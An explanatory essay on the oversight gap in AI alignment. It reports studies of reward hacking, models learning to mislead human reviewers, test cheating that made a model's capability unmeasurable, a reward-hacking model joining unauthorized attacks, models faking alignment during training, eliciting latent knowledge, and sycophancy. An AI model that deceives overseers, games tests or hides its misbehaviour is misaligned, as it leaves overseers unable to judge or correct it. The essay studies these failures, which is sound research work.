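Even if an overseer could judge every training example correctly, the system she trained could still learn the wrong goal, like the maze system that went to red objects instead of doors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, made this point about the Go example when he read a draft of Cotra's post. He commented that ground truth nobody can corrupt solves some alignment problems, but not inner alignment. Cotra revised her text to claim only that Go has no *outer* alignment problem.

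Hubinger expects much of the danger to come from inner alignment. At the start of 2024 he described three ways it could fail catastrophically. He put a 5–10% chance on pretraining alone producing a misaligned system, and has since lowered this to 1–5%. He put 10–15% on reinforcement learning bringing out a misaligned persona, one of the many characters that a language model can imitate. He put 20–25% on failure from long training on tasks that reward gathering resources and influence, such as running a business. A system with its own goals would then have a reason to behave well during training to keep those goals from being changed, so its overseer could score every action correctly without ever giving it a reason to change.

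Still, the oversight gap makes inner alignment harder. Hubinger points out that the misaligned personas found so far have been easy to deal with because people could see the misalignment. The models often wrote down their bad intentions in their reasoning. If overseers could no longer recognize bad behavior, they could not tell whether a fix had worked. He therefore wants researchers to develop interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. More capable models will get better at pretending to be aligned during tests, but he sees no equally basic reason why they should get better at not thinking about the pretense.

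So closing the oversight gap would not be enough to make AI systems safe. That is a reason not to treat outer alignment as the whole problem, but the gap can still be central to outer alignment. Cotra made a similarly limited claim in 2021. She considered a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so, the scariest single risk, but she thought a significant share of the danger came from more mundane failures of outer alignment.

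### Reward as a chisel

Alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks the usual picture misdescribes what reward does. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he imagines someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which reinforces the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Because those thoughts were about pizza and friends, the person comes to care about both. Turner expects that a robot rewarded for putting trash in a can would likewise learn habits concerned with trash. It would not scheme to press its own reward button, because training had never reinforced any thoughts about the button.

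In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, published later that year, Turner used this idea to argue against the outer/inner division. As he described the strategy behind it, developers find an objective that captures what people want, train the system on it, and get the system to care about nothing else. Turner thinks this would produce a system that cares about evaluations. For example, if a simulated expert estimates how many diamonds each plan will yield, the system will look for plans that fool the expert. Turner is 95% confident that any objective for a real-world task would contain mistakes that a superintelligent system could exploit. He would rather build a system that cares about diamonds and has no interest in finding those mistakes. In his view, reward can shape what a system cares about without matching it, as a chisel shapes a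 statue without looking like it.

Christiano partly agrees about the division. In an interview that Turner quotes, he says that nobody can look at a system and point to which part is outer alignment and which is inner. He mostly uses the terms to describe a strategy of first finding a good objective and then building a system that has adopted it.

However, the argument about oversight does not require a system that pursues reward. Suppose a model writes a plausible but false explanation, and the overseer approves it. On Turner's own account, training then strengthens whatever produced the explanation. The model will produce more explanations of that sort even if it never modeled the overseer.

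Turner's point does change how good the overseer has to be. A single exploitable mistake anywhere in her judgment can ruin the result if a system searches for the highest possible score. But if training only reinforces what the system actually does, only the mistakes it runs into during training matter. A fallible overseer might then be good enough, especially if she is reliable early on, while the system's habits are forming. How much this helps depends on how often systems stumble on her mistakes, which is an empirical question.

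Turner wrote mainly about systems that start reinforcement learning without any concept of reward, and he noted that he had not analyzed what pretraining on text would change. Language models encounter text about reward during pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since said that, partly for this reason, he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary training to produce a system that cares mainly about its reward.

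### Tests instead of overseers

Developers may be able to shrink the class of fuzzy tasks until it contains little of importance. Automatic tests already provide the reward for much of the training in mathematics and coding. Leike thinks many areas of alignment research can be scored numerically too. For instance, automated auditing measures how well a released model behaves, and attacks by other AI systems measure how well safeguards hold up. For the remaining areas, he suggests writing a careful rubric, letting models optimize against it, and revising it until it is hard to exploit.

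A commenter on Leike's essay doubts that the fuzzy parts can be separated this way. Someone who writes research code makes dozens of small judgments, such as how to make the code readable, what to plot and which odd pattern is worth reporting. A test of the final result checks few of these. If every part of a project involves such judgments, there are too many to check separately. Models also learn to pass tests in ways the testers did not intend, so somebody has to watch for this with each new test.

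Radhakrishnan proposes a more promising version of the idea. He thinks fields people can evaluate are not necessarily easier than fields they can't. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard as alignment research, but people have worked on cryptography for longer and are better at judging it. Developers could therefore train a system on hard problems in fields with reliable supervision and hope that what it learns carries over to alignment research. He expects this to be easier than getting a system to generalize from easy problems to hard ones.

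If skill and honesty carried over between fields, the oversight gap would matter much less than the four-step argument suggests. The main risk, as Radhakrishnan acknowledges, is that a system deliberately deceiving its developers could tell which tasks they can check and behave well only on those. He thinks people will eventually need systems to generalize to harder problems as well, though probably only after AI has transformed the world.

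### Disagreement about values

Some people think the real difficulty is deciding whose values an AI system should follow. A commenter on Cotra's post foresaw "thorny meta-ethical challenges" that experiments on medical advice would not capture. People mostly agree on what makes medical advice good, but not on how much to give to charity or whether to deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

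Another commenter replied that an AI system stuck on questions like these would be a sign that people had already mostly succeeded. Most human values are too obvious to mention. Nobody debates, for example, whether an AI system may give its user a heart attack so that he falls onto the approval button. Avoiding outcomes that would be disastrous for everyone depends mainly on obvious values like this one.

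That is a good reply about catastrophe, but it is less convincing about ordinary politics. A pension reform moves money between generations, and people would still argue about who should pay even if they could forecast its effects perfectly. But settling that argument would not tell them whether a particular reform will work as intended. People also need to know roughly what a proposal will do before they can bargain over it, so disagreement about values is harder to resolve when nobody can judge the proposals.

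Disagreement about values may well be the harder problem, but unlike the oversight gap, it does not automatically grow as AI systems become more capable.

### Leaving the hard part to an AI researcher

Leike does not think people have to supervise superintelligence themselves. In his January 2026 essay, he sets the much easier goal of building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. People could follow its work because it would be at a human level in their own field. The model would then work out how to align more capable systems. In 2023 he told Filan that the model would probably start with the next version of itself.

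Much of this is already happening. According to Leike, by the end of 2025 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the reading of models' records. An earlier model had already passed the brainstorming interview that the team gives job applicants.

Filan asked Leike whether using AI for alignment research requires solving alignment first. An AI system that can do this research has to be creative, good at planning and knowledgeable about how AI systems go wrong. If people can already align a system like that, what is left for it to solve? Leike answered that it could do useful work on small, well-defined tasks without having any long-term goals. Filan objected that even a small task such as deciding what to try next requires a view of the whole project. Leike replied that a person could judge whether the suggested direction looked better than any they could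 have thought of.

But this is a fuzzy judgment about work that may be better than the overseer's own, and according to the argument, her judgment becomes unreliable for such work. In the same interview, Leike said that people could not look at all the work of a system equivalent to millions of researchers and would miss important bugs. If the system works at a human level, the overseer has enough skill to judge its work, at least at first, but she still doesn't have time to check all of it.

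If AI systems do most of the checking as well, their mistakes need to be independent. The commenter who doubted that fuzzy judgments can be separated out thinks shared mistakes are a bigger obstacle to automating alignment research than any lack of research taste in the models. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticize each other. If copies of one model, or a few closely related models, do all the research, they may all make the same mistake and fail to catch it.

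Human science is sometimes slow to correct itself. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that contained clear evidence of fraud. The paper helped cement a theory that guided the field for nearly twenty years, possibly in the wrong direction. The article warns that AI research could drift as far off course in months, as each generation of models passes its blind spots on to the next. It also cites a study in which language models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they were.

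Leike suggests having models try many ideas and then replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication catches accidental errors very well, but it is much less effective against a mistake that every copy of the model makes, unless the copies differ or an experiment gives a clear answer that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

Hubinger supports the plan but wants people to keep working on the hard problems too. He argues that without this experience, they will not know what to ask of an automated researcher or how to give it useful feedback. People may also run into the hard problems before AI systems can do the research alone. Leike's plan therefore greatly narrows the gap that people must close first, and leaves the rest to systems whose work people will still have to evaluate.

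### What "central" can mean

Hubinger's 2025 definition of outer alignment makes the oversight gap central to it, so no experiment could show otherwise. The evidence also doesn't support the much bolder claim that the gap is the largest danger from AI. Hubinger gives his highest figure to a failure of inner alignment and none to outer alignment.

A more defensible claim is that the oversight gap is central because, unlike some other ways a training objective can go wrong, it widens as AI progresses unless new methods are found. A reward model that mispredicts its raters can improve with more comparisons, and systems have become less likely to misread instructions as they have learned more about people. But a more capable system does not make its overseer a better judge, and it has more chances to learn her mistakes.

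This claim applies only to work that nobody can fully check by other means, and even there the oversight gap could matter less than it seems. If capable systems reliably learned what their overseers meant, even when the overseers rewarded something else, the gap would remain but do much less harm.

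## What happens when training optimizes against a judge who makes mistakes

The harm from a judge's mistakes depends on how often the system runs into them, and training can make a rare mistake very common.

Suppose, in an invented example, that 1% of a model's answers contain a certain flaw, and that the judge scores every flawed answer above any sound one. The judge could be a person, a reward model or a set of tests. For each prompt, the developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-n sampling. A flawed answer wins unless all n answers are sound, so

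$$P(\text{flawed answer wins}) = 1 - 0.99^n$$

The chance that the judge picks a flawed answer is 1% when there is only one answer, about 10% when it chooses from ten, 63% from a hundred and 99% from five hundred. An audit of the judge on a hundred random answers will find about one mistake, even though the same judge picks a flawed answer almost every time it chooses the best of five hundred.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Developers often subtract a penalty, with strength β, from the score when the model drifts from its starting point. Training that reaches its optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the answer's score, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose flawed answers start with a 1% share and score exactly one point more than sound ones. Training with β = 1 raises their share to 2.7%. Weaker penalties let it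 rise further, to 60% with β = 0.2 and 99.6% with β = 0.1.

The example assumes that the judge prefers the flawed answers. If the judge failed to notice the flaw and scored these answers like any others, best-of-n would still pick them 1% of the time. So systematic errors, which a judge makes repeatedly in the same kind of case, matter most, especially when they raise the score.

### How quality rises and then falls

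Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in training against a reward model. They needed to know the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as ground truth. They used this model to label which answer in each pair was better, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked how both that model and the 6-billion-parameter model scored its answers.

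The small model's score kept rising. The true score rose at first and then fell.

To measure how far optimization had gone, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the starting model. This is the average of $\ln(P_{\text{new}}/P_{\text{start}})$ over the new model's answers, the same quantity that the penalty on drifting keeps down. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

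$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

They defined the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence. Picking the best of 10 answers gives a d of about 1.2, and picking the best of 500 gives about 2.3. The true quality R then followed two curves, one for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

R is the improvement over the starting model, which scores 0. The constant a sets how quickly quality improves with distance, and b sets how quickly the judge's errors reduce that improvement. Both constants differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data it was trained on.

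The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, equivalent to picking the best of about 150 answers. The improvement is gone at d = 4, though getting there would take about 24 million answers per prompt. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. It can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

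Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, however high the score goes. Such noise wastes effort but doesn't make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a reward model may keep preferring longer answers well past the point where length helps. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so optimizing against them lowered quality less.

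A less worrying result was that a language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model more than one with 1.2 billion did. Quality peaked at almost the same distance for both. This is weak evidence against the idea that more capable systems will always find more of their overseer's mistakes. But the researchers tried only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its judge on purpose. They warn that the curves may not hold for systems that are.

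Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Penalizing long answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the rise and fall in quality as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

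Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data that the reward model learns from. Their theory treats each possible answer as having a quality drawn at random from a bell curve, and the comparisons as clues about which answers are best. The largest possible improvement is then roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. When K is small, quality grows with √K, which is the d of the earlier curves. Once K exceeds about ln M, the comparisons can't tell the developer which of the remaining answers are better, and pushing further only risks exploiting errors.

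Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(ln M) by only 1.4. In experiments across that range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth, the formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. A plain logarithm fit nearly as well for the smallest reward models, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact square root. Aouad and colleagues did not train a language model with reinforcement learning or use human ratings.

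All these experiments treat the stand-in's judgment as correct, a limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledged in 2022. They therefore show how a reward model departs from its raters, but not how the raters' own judgments differ from the truth.

### When people are the judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can also exploit the mistakes of real people. They used two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The model's answers and programs could both be checked for correctness. Several people with no time limit had settled the correct answers to the questions, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests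 each.

The researchers trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, using three rewards. For the passages, they used either a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments or a general one built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This resembled how people checked programs in a pilot study, where reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

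Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Passages, specialized reward | Passages, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
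| Reviewers' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. True accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports accuracy of about 52% before training and 50% after for the passages with the general reward, no better than guessing between two answers. They measured about 35% accuracy for the programming model before reinforcement learning.

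With the specialized reward, reviewers were wrong more often than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, since the readers used their full three minutes in both cases and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewer tried. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program failed the reviewer's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

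Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong, which suggests that the reward caused the problem. A method that reads a network's internal activity had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the models in this study.

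### A disputed result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally meant to build on this work, but found that its training setup made it nearly impossible for a model to answer correctly. The code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input did not include the passage at all, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

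They then repeated the training with the general reward, but showed both models the passages and used a newer language model that could read longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they left the text out again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking did not return. So the missing text probably explains why the original model failed to improve, but doesn't fully explain why it got worse as its score rose.

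*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say widely used training software commonly cuts off long texts. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long text either. They still consider the deception unintended, but they now describe the study as a "model organism", an artificial case built to study a problem. A commenter objected that the original paper had presented its setup as ordinary practice.

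The critics' case is strong for the passage questions, though they reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human reviews. It is weaker for programming. The code for that task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but even the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

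The study is therefore poor evidence about how often normal RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but better evidence about what happens when the judge can't see what makes an answer right. Training then rewards persuasion because nothing else affects the score. The rerun suggests that a model will learn to answer correctly when it has the information it needs and the judge can recognize a correct answer. Someone overseeing a more capable system may have all the relevant documents but be unable to understand them, which would leave her in the same position as the reward model that never saw the passage.

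*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48% to more than 80%. It also reports that empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements became more frequent on simulated shopping tasks. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that reward models can also learn from human ratings to reward agreement with the user, and that training then amplifies the flattery.

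### Tests have gaps too

Unlike a human judge's ratings, test results aren't affected by fatigue or charm, but tests cover only what their writer thought to check. A program that detects the tests and returns the expected answers gets the same reward as one that works.

A model that learns to cheat on tests can also start behaving badly in other situations. This is an example of "emergent misalignment", in which training a model into one narrow fault leads to wider bad behavior. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) reported this effect in models trained in Anthropic's own environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed this up at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), and released their code and models so that people outside Anthropic can study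 the effect.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that measured misalignment rose clearly when its models began to reward-hack, but not in training runs where the model never discovered a hack. Some models were trained with "inoculation prompting", in which the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the test is acceptable there. These models still hacked, but they scored about as well on alignment as models that had never learned to. One plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking rules learns to be the sort of system that breaks rules, and that it doesn't learn this when the hacking is allowed.

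The researchers then tried to teach models the same attitude through made-up documents explaining that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The models adopted the belief and defended it in debate and under hostile questioning, but it did not protect them when they learned to hack. A model's stated views on cheating may therefore be a poor predictor of how learning to cheat changes it.

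In 2026, AI agents attacked outside computer systems during tests of their abilities, and Anthropic investigated whether reward hacking could have contributed. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model that the company deliberately trained to reward-hack. The model took part in unauthorized attacks in every simulated version of the recent incidents, in one case to get an answer key. An earlier version, from before this training, never did. The conclusion is tentative because studying a model trained to cheat can show what reward hacking can lead to, but not how often it does so in normal training.

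The same experiment weakens the evidence from automated audits that Jan Leike found encouraging in January 2026, because the hacking model's misalignment was very hard to detect with ordinary behavioral tests. Similarly, Anthropic's pre-release audits of its real models had not detected misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

### When cheating changes the measurement

Cheating also makes it harder to find out what a model can do. METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

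METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way. For example, it sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the problem. The result depends almost entirely on what one does with these attempts:

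| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the cheated tasks are excluded, though that leaves only five tasks. If the model would have solved some of the cheated tasks honestly, 30% is too low, but nobody can tell from these attempts how many it would have solved.

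METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a reliable measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors. A set of tests could not settle the matter alone, because someone first had to decide which passes were real. The rate of cheating also depends on how testers word the tasks, so the figures don't reveal how much of the behavior came from training. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

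METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model cheated, because if the company and its testers could catch this, they would probably also have noticed something worse. METR would worry more if a later model cheated much less, because that model might have learned to hide its cheating. Test results can look the same whether developers have fixed the problem or the model is hiding it well.

### How far better tests, restraint and more judges help

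A more accurate judge lets fewer flawed answers win. If 0.1% of answers fool the judge instead of 1%, picking the top-rated of 500 answers selects a flawed one 39% of the time instead of 99%. But with 5,000 answers to choose from, the chance returns to 99%. A judge that is fooled one-tenth as often therefore allows about ten times as many attempts at the same risk. As developers put more computing power into reinforcement learning, they have to keep improving the judge to prevent the risk from rising.

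Giving the judge better information can help more than adding tests of the same kind. The rerun of Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how much can change when both the model and its judge can see the passage. Anthropic has also renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward bad behavior, and thinks changes to its training environments explain an improvement in its models. But it expects reducing reward hacking to get harder as models advance. People can only close the gaps they notice, which may leave the model with the others.

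Another option is to optimize less. In the opening example, choosing among ten answers instead of five hundred cuts the chance of a flawed one from 99% to 10%, but it also gives up much of the improvement in the sound answers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping training early and did not yield better answers at a given distance from that model. Developers who have dropped the penalty when training on automatic tests have lost this limited protection.

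The larger difficulty is knowing when to stop optimizing. Gao and colleagues could see true quality peak because they had defined it themselves. A developer with only the judge's scores sees them keep rising even after true quality has peaked. More ratings from the same overseer may not help, since Wen and colleagues' reviewers approved more answers even as they made more mistakes. The developer needs a small sample of answers that someone has checked much more carefully, but such a check may not exist for work beyond everyone's ability. Under the formula from Aouad and colleagues, twice as many comparisons would justify choosing among about twice as many answers, but the formula does not give the right number to start from.

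Developers can also collect fresh ratings during training and fit a new reward model to the answers that the current system produces. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of dividing training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, as an improvement of

$$b\,d\,\ln k$$

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further round adds less than the one before. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same across rounds and that the distances from each round can be summed. Retraining also only brings a reward model back in line with its raters' opinions, even where those opinions are wrong.

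Ensembles combine several judges so that an answer has to convince more than one. Suppose there are three judges, each overrating a different, independent 1% of answers, and the developer uses the lowest of their three scores. All three overrate only one answer in a million, so the highest-scoring of 500 answers is flawed about 0.05% of the time. If half of each judge's mistakes are instead common to all three, the whole panel overrates 0.5% of answers, and the highest-scoring of 500 is flawed 92% of the time.

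Experiments with real reward models fall between these extremes. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title gives its main result, that "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Training more reward models on the same people's ratings won't remove those people's mistakes, because all the models will learn them. A panel is more useful when its members have different evidence, for instance if one runs the program and another reads it.

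## When a system reports what its overseer will believe

An overseer who can't judge a piece of work might ask the system that produced it whether anything is wrong. The system often has the relevant information, since it had to work out what its plan would do. But training also shaped this answer, and if the overseer couldn't judge the work, she may not be able to judge the answer either.

### The diamond and the camera

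In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this difficulty into a research problem, usually called ELK. They wrote the paper for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. Their example is a vault full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system does. The system's predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest.

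Some of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might leave a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief walks out with the real one. The video would look perfect, so people would rate it highly. Yet the predictor must have represented the trick in some form, or it couldn't have predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond. More cameras might help for a while, but the owner would have to keep adding them as her own security system found ways to fool them.

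So the developers add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter. It reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" To train it, they let a weak AI run the vault with actions simple enough that people can tell what happened. They then reward the reporter for giving the same answers that people give.

This training could produce two very different reporters. A direct translator finds the predictor's record of where the diamond is and puts it into words, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions and reports that conclusion.

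| What happens | A person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it after clumsy, obvious tampering | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it after flawless tampering | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

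Both reporters receive full scores on the first three rows and differ only on the last, the only case where the owner needed to ask.

### Why more of the same data doesn't help

One way to see the problem is to treat the training labels as evidence about which reporter the developers have. Call the direct translator T and the human simulator S. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(T \mid \text{labels})}{P(S \mid \text{labels})} = \frac{P(T)}{P(S)} \times \prod_i \frac{P(\text{label}_i \mid T)}{P(\text{label}_i \mid S)}$$

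If people label every case correctly, both reporters predict every label equally well. Each fraction in the product is then 1, so even a million labels do not change the odds. Training a network does not literally apply Bayes' rule, but it also cannot distinguish the two reporters by their scores.

Mistaken labels make the problem worse by favouring the human simulator. Suppose each reporter errs at random 1% of the time (an invented figure). If a person is fooled and labels a stolen diamond as present, that label has a probability of 99% under the human simulator and 1% under the direct translator, so a single mistake moves the odds by a factor of 99 towards the simulator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines someone asking a system that reports what people will believe for a superintelligent insight, and being told that his outgroup causes all problems.

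*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved versions of both points. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn, every system that performs optimally under the evaluator's scores simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, as long as the training depends only on behavior and doesn't favor any system over equally capable ones.

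The second theorem establishes a possibility but not its probability. It also concerns systems that respond optimally to every possible change in circumstances, which no real system does. It does not rule out methods that look inside the network, or training that somehow favors honest systems over equally capable dishonest ones.

All this can happen even when the overseer has the same data as the system. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone streams its laser-scanner readings to its owner, who can't interpret them.

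### A fix and its counterexample

ARC approached the problem as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who looks for a conceivable case in which the method produces a dishonest reporter.

One proposal was to have a trusted person run the vault and try to fool the people watching. Suppose a hundred software flaws would let someone tamper with the camera. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. The observers check for 12, 17 and 90, find nothing, and conclude that the diamond is safe. The operator knows this is wrong, so the developers train the reporter on the operator's answers. This training penalizes a reporter that copies the observers, but not the direct translator.

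The breaker's reply is a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for all one hundred flaws. It catches every flaw the operator can and again ties with the direct translator. But suppose the AI system later exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows. The simulated person wouldn't notice, so the reporter would answer that the diamond is safe. The operator's labels improve the reporter, but only as far as people can understand what is happening.

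More recently, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes deliberately training a model under overseers of varying quality, telling it which standard applies each time, and then asking the deployed model for the answers an ideal evaluator would want. The model might learn how answers change as overseers improve and extrapolate that trend to the truth. But it might instead simulate the best overseer it was trained under, which would have earned the same training score.

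ARC's counterexamples are hypothetical, so a method that fails in one of them could still work in reality. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that ordinary training would find the direct translator, since the predictor has already inferred what happened. They wanted a method that was certain to work because they feared that people would get little warning before an ordinary one failed. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* said that ARC could break every strategy it had thought of so far, and that such failures "may or may not come up in practice".

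### Sycophancy

Nobody has caught a deployed system acting as a full human simulator, and it is hard to see how anyone would, since the two reporters differ only where people are fooled. Researchers can observe a related behavior, sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the cost of accuracy. They test for it by asking a model questions to which they know the answers while posing as a user who doesn't.

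The resemblance is imperfect, because a sycophantic model usually has to be told what the user thinks, whereas a human simulator would infer it. Some sycophancy is also just flattery, with no fact at stake. But when a model answers a question correctly and then switches to the user's wrong answer after the user mentions it, this shows that knowing the truth and reporting it are separate abilities.

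In an early measurement recounted in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues then looked at answers in which five assistants matched the user's views, gave way to the user on facts or copied the user's errors.

In April 2025 the problem reached the general public. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

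The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' opinion, which it later called the wrong decision. Users were the overseers whose approval had shaped the model, so asking them whether they liked it could not reveal that their approval was the problem.

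By 2026 researchers were measuring several distinct aspects of sycophancy. SYCON Bench tests how quickly a model abandons its position under pressure in long conversations, and how often it changes sides. ELEPHANT measures how much a model affirms the way users want to see themselves. A *Nature* paper from April 2026, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in *Science* in March 2026 that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act for others' benefit and promotes dependence, a result that *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) draws on.

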